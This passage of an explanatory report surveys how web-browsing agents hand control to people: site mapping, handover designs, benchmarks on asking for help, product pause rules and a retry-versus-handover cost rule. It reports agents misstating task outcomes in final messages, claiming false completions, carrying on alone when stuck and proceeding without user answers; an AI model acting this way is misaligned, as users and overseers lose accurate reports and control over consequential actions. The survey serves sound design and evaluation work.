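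R2D2 navigated better but still failed some tasks after reaching the right pages. In 30.3% of these failures, its notes were too pessimistic. For example, the agent concluded that a service was broken when another button would have worked. Such a note can make the agent give up, which ends the loop.

*WebNavigator* (2026) maps a site before the agent starts, using a program without a language model to click through the site and save each page it finds. When the agent requests a page, such as the one for editing a product, the system retrieves up to 30 similar screenshots, a model picks one, and the harness follows the shortest route there. With GPT-4o, the system solved 49.9% of WebArena tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it solved 63.3%. The agent ran out of steps in only 9.1% of the remaining failures, while in 58.7% it reached the right page but then made a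 mistake.

Mapping works best on sites that many people use and that rarely change, such as a company's own administration pages. On a site the user visits only once, exploring every menu could take longer than the task. A program that clicks through a live account could also delete or buy something, so *WebNavigator* lets its operator list actions to avoid.

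## Handing the browser to a person: the AgentBay test

When retrying and replanning both fail, an agent can still pass control of the browser to a person. Some handovers are planned. An agent without a password must stop at the login page, and many users want to press "Pay" themselves. Others are unplanned and happen when the agent meets an obstacle it can't clear, such as a CAPTCHA or an advertisement over the button it needs.

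A fixed rule can trigger a planned handover, for example by pausing the run whenever a page contains a password field. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental Microsoft system that applies a similar rule to approvals. Its developers marked each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. A click may be irreversible, so a language model determines whether approval is needed. An unplanned handover is harder to trigger because the model or the harness has to detect that the agent is stuck and that another attempt isn't worthwhile.

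### One handover, step by step

Suppose an agent has to download an electricity bill, and a chat window covers the "Download" link.

1. The agent clicks the link, and the harness reports that the chat window is in the way. The agent tries the window's close button and then the Escape key, but the page doesn't change.
2. The harness pauses the run and notifies the user: "A chat window covers the download link. Please close it."
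3. The user opens the live session, which is the agent's own browser with its logins and half-filled forms, not a fresh copy of the page.
4. The user drags the window aside and presses "Resume".
5. The harness takes a new snapshot, and the model reads it before choosing an action.

The agent needs the new snapshot partly because the user may have done more than it asked, such as downloading the bill.

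Systems differ in how much the agent learns about what the person did. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that records the person's clicks and typing. GPT-4o rewrites them as actions in the agent's format, which become part of the history the agent reads. OpenAI says ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots while the user is in control. This protects passwords, but the agent may then have to infer what the user did from the resulting page alone. If the user has already paid and the page doesn't show it, the agent could pay again. A short note from the user on returning control would reduce that risk.

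### The AgentBay test

AgentBay is an Alibaba Cloud service that runs agents on remote computers and lets a person take over through a live stream of the screen. The paper *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test of a ReAct agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chrome. The agent either worked alone or could ask a person to take over.

**The results may not be real measurements.** In their list of contributions, Piao and colleagues describe their evaluation as "with hypothetical data". They don't explain the phrase. It could be left over from a draft with placeholder numbers, or the published numbers could themselves be invented. They are:

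| Task | Agent alone | With handover | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text under a floating advertisement | 27% | 97% | 70 | 259% |
| Getting past a CAPTCHA | 64% | 95% | 31 | 48% |
| Entering a password | Not possible | 100% | – | – |

The "more than 48%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain on CAPTCHAs, where success rose by 31 percentage points from 64%.

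The evaluation section doesn't resolve the doubt. It doesn't report the number of trials, the websites or tasks used, the rule for when the agent asked for help, or anything about the people who helped. Without the number of trials, readers can't calculate a margin of error. The times are also inconsistent. People took 5–8 seconds on average to close an advertisement and 15–20 seconds to complete a CAPTCHA, yet the summary puts the average intervention at 15–30 seconds.

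Even if the data are real, the password result is little evidence about recovery, because the agent had no password and could only succeed with a person's help. The 27% is also hard to interpret, because Piao and colleagues don't specify whether their agent read the DOM or only screenshots.

Employees of the company that sells AgentBay wrote the paper, and elsewhere in it they draw strong conclusions from little data. Another agent completed five of 14 tasks (35.71%) on an ordinary computer and six (42.86%) in AgentBay. They present this one-task difference as proof that AgentBay is easier for agents to use.

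It is plausible that people help with advertisements and CAPTCHAs, but the AgentBay figures shouldn't count as evidence of how much.

### People and agents sharing a browser

CowPilot provides better evidence, though from a small study. Its agent shows each proposed action for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent at any point, take some steps and hand back control. Ou and colleagues compared this arrangement with agents and people working alone on 27 WebArena tasks:

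| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

When paired with GPT-4o, the person took about a ninth as many steps as when working alone. The pair scored six points higher than a person working alone, but that difference is less than two tasks, so it doesn't show that the pair is more accurate. With the weaker Llama model, the person did almost half the work, and the pair succeeded less often than the person alone.

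Three of the researchers served as the human participants, and they may have known the tasks and how the agent usually behaved better than ordinary users would. They also watched the run and decided when to step in. The study therefore measures how the agent performs with supervision, and can't show whether an unsupervised agent would have asked for help at the right moments.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using the CowPilot agent across 400 runs. On average, people were active for 23.9 of 117.0 seconds on assigned tasks and 13.8 of 85.5 seconds on tasks they chose themselves. They stepped in when the agent was looping, when it struggled with dropdowns or CAPTCHAs, and when its actions revealed a preference they hadn't mentioned, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some rarely intervened, some made brief corrections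 and handed back control, and others tended to step in late and finish the task themselves.

Magentic-UI let its agent ask for help from a simulated user instead of a person. On 162 GAIA questions, the system solved 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also reviewed the agent's plan at the start and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the requests for help.

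### Do agents know when to ask?

If AgentBay's CAPTCHA figures are real, its agent was very good at asking for help when it needed it. The agent failed 36% of the time when working alone and 5% when it could hand the browser to a person. Assuming that handover caused no failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, the person rescued 31 of every 36 runs that would have failed, so the agent must have asked for help in at least 86% of them.

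Models did much worse in Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. The researchers, at the company Scale AI, took 300 coding and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. For example, a question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only if the question concerned one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps it asked about:

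| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Gaps asked about | Coding, all facts given | Coding, must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

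The scoring makes the drop steeper, because a task counts as solved only if the agent fills every gap. If an agent has a 61% chance of asking about each gap, independently of the others, it will ask about all four in a typical task only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). A missing fact is also easier to overlook than a CAPTCHA. Even so, the models asked too little, and only 26% to 57% of their questions concerned a real gap, depending on the model and type of task. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It then solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and databases.

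Newer models ask users questions more often, but not necessarily about missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks, each rewritten by simulated users who sometimes left out requirements. On tasks such as ordering or sending something, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3%, compared with 6.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 2.8% for Grok 4.6. Of the 609 questions the nine models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

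Forcing an agent to ask questions didn't help either. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per run. This is partly because the simulated users gave unreliable answers. In the main experiment, 78% of their answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Real users might give better answers.

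The test's scoring also penalized some proper handovers. Some simulated users asked for a draft or wanted to take the last step themselves. On these tasks, 343 runs scored lower than runs with the original wording. In 138 of those 343, the agent had stopped exactly where the user wanted, but the checker counted the missing submission as a failure.

Predicting when a real person would step in is also difficult. Guo and colleagues scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.286, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.231 and GPT-4o 0.198, while asking before every step scores 0.257. Training the open model Gemma 27B on recorded runs raised its score to 0.302, which is still low. When they put such trained models into a live agent, 16 people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the agent without them. Twelve of the 16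 had never used the earlier version, and the ratings measure satisfaction, not completed tasks.

### Handover rules in current products

Commercial agents use rules for some of this instead of relying on the model's judgment. The published rules mostly cover planned handovers, and they change quickly. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the remote browser in ChatGPT Work could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task that required either stopped. A later version describes a secure form where the user enters a password and any two-factor code, and the agent then continues.

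The main rules in late 2026 are:

| Product | When it pauses |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | For missing information, sign-in or confirmation |
| ChatGPT agent | At a login, where it asks the user to take over |
| ChatGPT agent in the Atlas browser | On sensitive sites such as banks, to make sure the user is watching |
| Claude in Chrome, "Automatically approve" | When its own safety review finds that an action needs approval |
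| Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve" | Before each action |

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes the Atlas rule, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, Claude's side panel starts in the automatic mode, so users who want to review every action have to change the setting.

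An agent that pauses to ask the user may still end up making the decision itself. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that in some cases the agent can go ahead if the user doesn't answer. That may be reasonable for a question about hotel preferences, but not for a payment.

The takeover can also fail. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes couldn't take control because the interface had frozen. CAPTCHAs rejected two of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI even after they took over. A person who takes over a remote session may inherit its bad reputation with the site's bot check. In that case, the user would do better to open the site in their own browser.

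### When is another attempt cheaper than a handover?

Here is a simple rule for an agent that is stuck, offered as an illustration. Let another attempt cost *k*. It succeeds with probability *r*. With probability *s* it goes wrong without anyone noticing, which causes a loss *L*. Otherwise the agent hands over, at a cost *h* in the person's time and attention. The expected cost of trying again is

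*k* + *sL* + (1 − *r* − *s*)*h*

Handing over immediately costs *h*. Subtracting (1 − *r* − *s*)*h* from both sides shows that trying again is cheaper when

*k* + *sL* < (*r* + *s*)*h*

Suppose *k* is $0.10, *r* is 0.3 and *h* is $2. If silent errors are impossible (*s* = 0), the left side is $0.10 and the right side is $0.60, so the agent should try again. Now suppose *s* is 0.05 and *L* is $50, perhaps because the agent could order the wrong item. The left side becomes $2.60 and the right side $0.70, so the agent should hand the browser over. With these values of *k*, *r*, *s* and *h*, handing over is cheaper whenever a silent error would cost more than $12.

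Some of these numbers can be checked against real ones. At list prices, Li and colleagues' runs cost about $0.11 per step with GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 with Claude Opus 5.5, so *k* is about right for a one-step attempt. At $30 an hour, $2 buys four minutes of a person's time. People in the CowPilot recordings were active for less than half a minute per task, but someone who has to leave other work, read the request and find their place again could easily need four minutes.

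The value of *s* is the hardest to estimate. Li and colleagues checked the final messages of runs that scored lower than the original wording did. On tasks that change something on a site, the message misstated the outcome in 6% of these runs for Claude Opus 5.5, 14% for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If the same shares applied to single attempts that fail 70% of the time, *s* would be about 0.04, 0.10 and 0.27. This is a rough guess because the shares come from whole runs, but it suggests that 0.05 isn't pessimistic.

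An agent can also use the rule to decide when to stop retrying. In the earlier example of temporary faults, the next retry had a 7% chance of working after two failures and a 1% chance after three. With *s* = 0, another attempt is worthwhile if *r* exceeds *k*/*h*, or 5%. Retrying is therefore barely worthwhile after two failures and not worthwhile after three. This holds only for harmless actions such as reloading a product page.

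The rule works as written only if a handover always solves the problem. If the person might be asleep, fail or approve a mistake, *h* has to account for those risks too.

### Interruptions

An agent that keeps asking for help defeats its purpose. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), OpenAI's Operator repeatedly asked participants to take over and sign in to Google Slides, which they found unexpected and unwelcome. But another participant complained that the agent hadn't asked about their preferences. People seem to object more to badly chosen interruptions than to being interrupted at all.

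The Magentic-UI participants welcomed approval requests before payments and emails, but six of the 12 thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need one. Several wanted more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to get them all at once. Blind users interviewed for *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of desktop agents, also wanted an agent to ask before important clicks. One sometimes wanted only to know where they were, what the options were and what to do next, which an agent could tell them without taking over.

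Someone who has left the computer can't respond at once, and in the meantime a login may expire or a ticket may sell out. The harness can reduce these delays by prompting the user for everything foreseeable before the run starts, such as a login or a spending limit.

### Inattentive approval

A person who approves an action may not have checked it properly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, people worked with Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. Of the 31 attempts that didn't hit time limits or technical errors, the person and agent together got 16 wrong. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart held only two. The participants appear to be the same people as in the Magentic-UI study, so the two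 studies shouldn't count as separate evidence.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

These findings concern people checking an agent's work, which is harder than closing an advertisement. They suggest that a person approving an action should see exactly what they are approving, not the agent's description of it. Before a purchase, the harness could show the actual cart, with the product, quantity, price and delivery address.

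### Privacy

A handover can expose more information than the agent needs. Notebookcheck reports that the cloud browser's sign-in form sends the password directly to the remote browser, after a separate model checks whether the page looks like phishing. But hiding the password from the agent doesn't limit what it can see or do once the user has signed in. For example, a user who signs in to their email so the agent can find one receipt has, in practice, given it access to the whole mailbox.

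Local agents raise a similar problem. Claude in Chrome takes screenshots of the active tab when the user opens its side panel, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. Users can limit the exposure by closing unrelated pages and signing out when the task is finished. People differ in what they will accept. Two Magentic-UI participants wanted the convenience of an agent that knows their passwords, while two others wanted full control of their passwords.

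### Agents that never notice they are stuck

Some agents never realize that they need help. Others realize it and carry on alone, as GLM-5 did on Zillow.

The harness can therefore request the handover itself. It can count repeated actions, clicks that don't change the page, and returns to the same bot check, then pause the run when any count reaches a fixed limit. One participant in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025) asked for something similar, "a clearly defined signal" of when a person should intervene. Fixed limits will sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to succeed, but they don't rely on the model's estimate of its own progress.

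These signals don't catch false completions, though. In the BreakingWeb product return, the page changed as expected and nothing repeated, so none of them would have triggered a handoff to a person.
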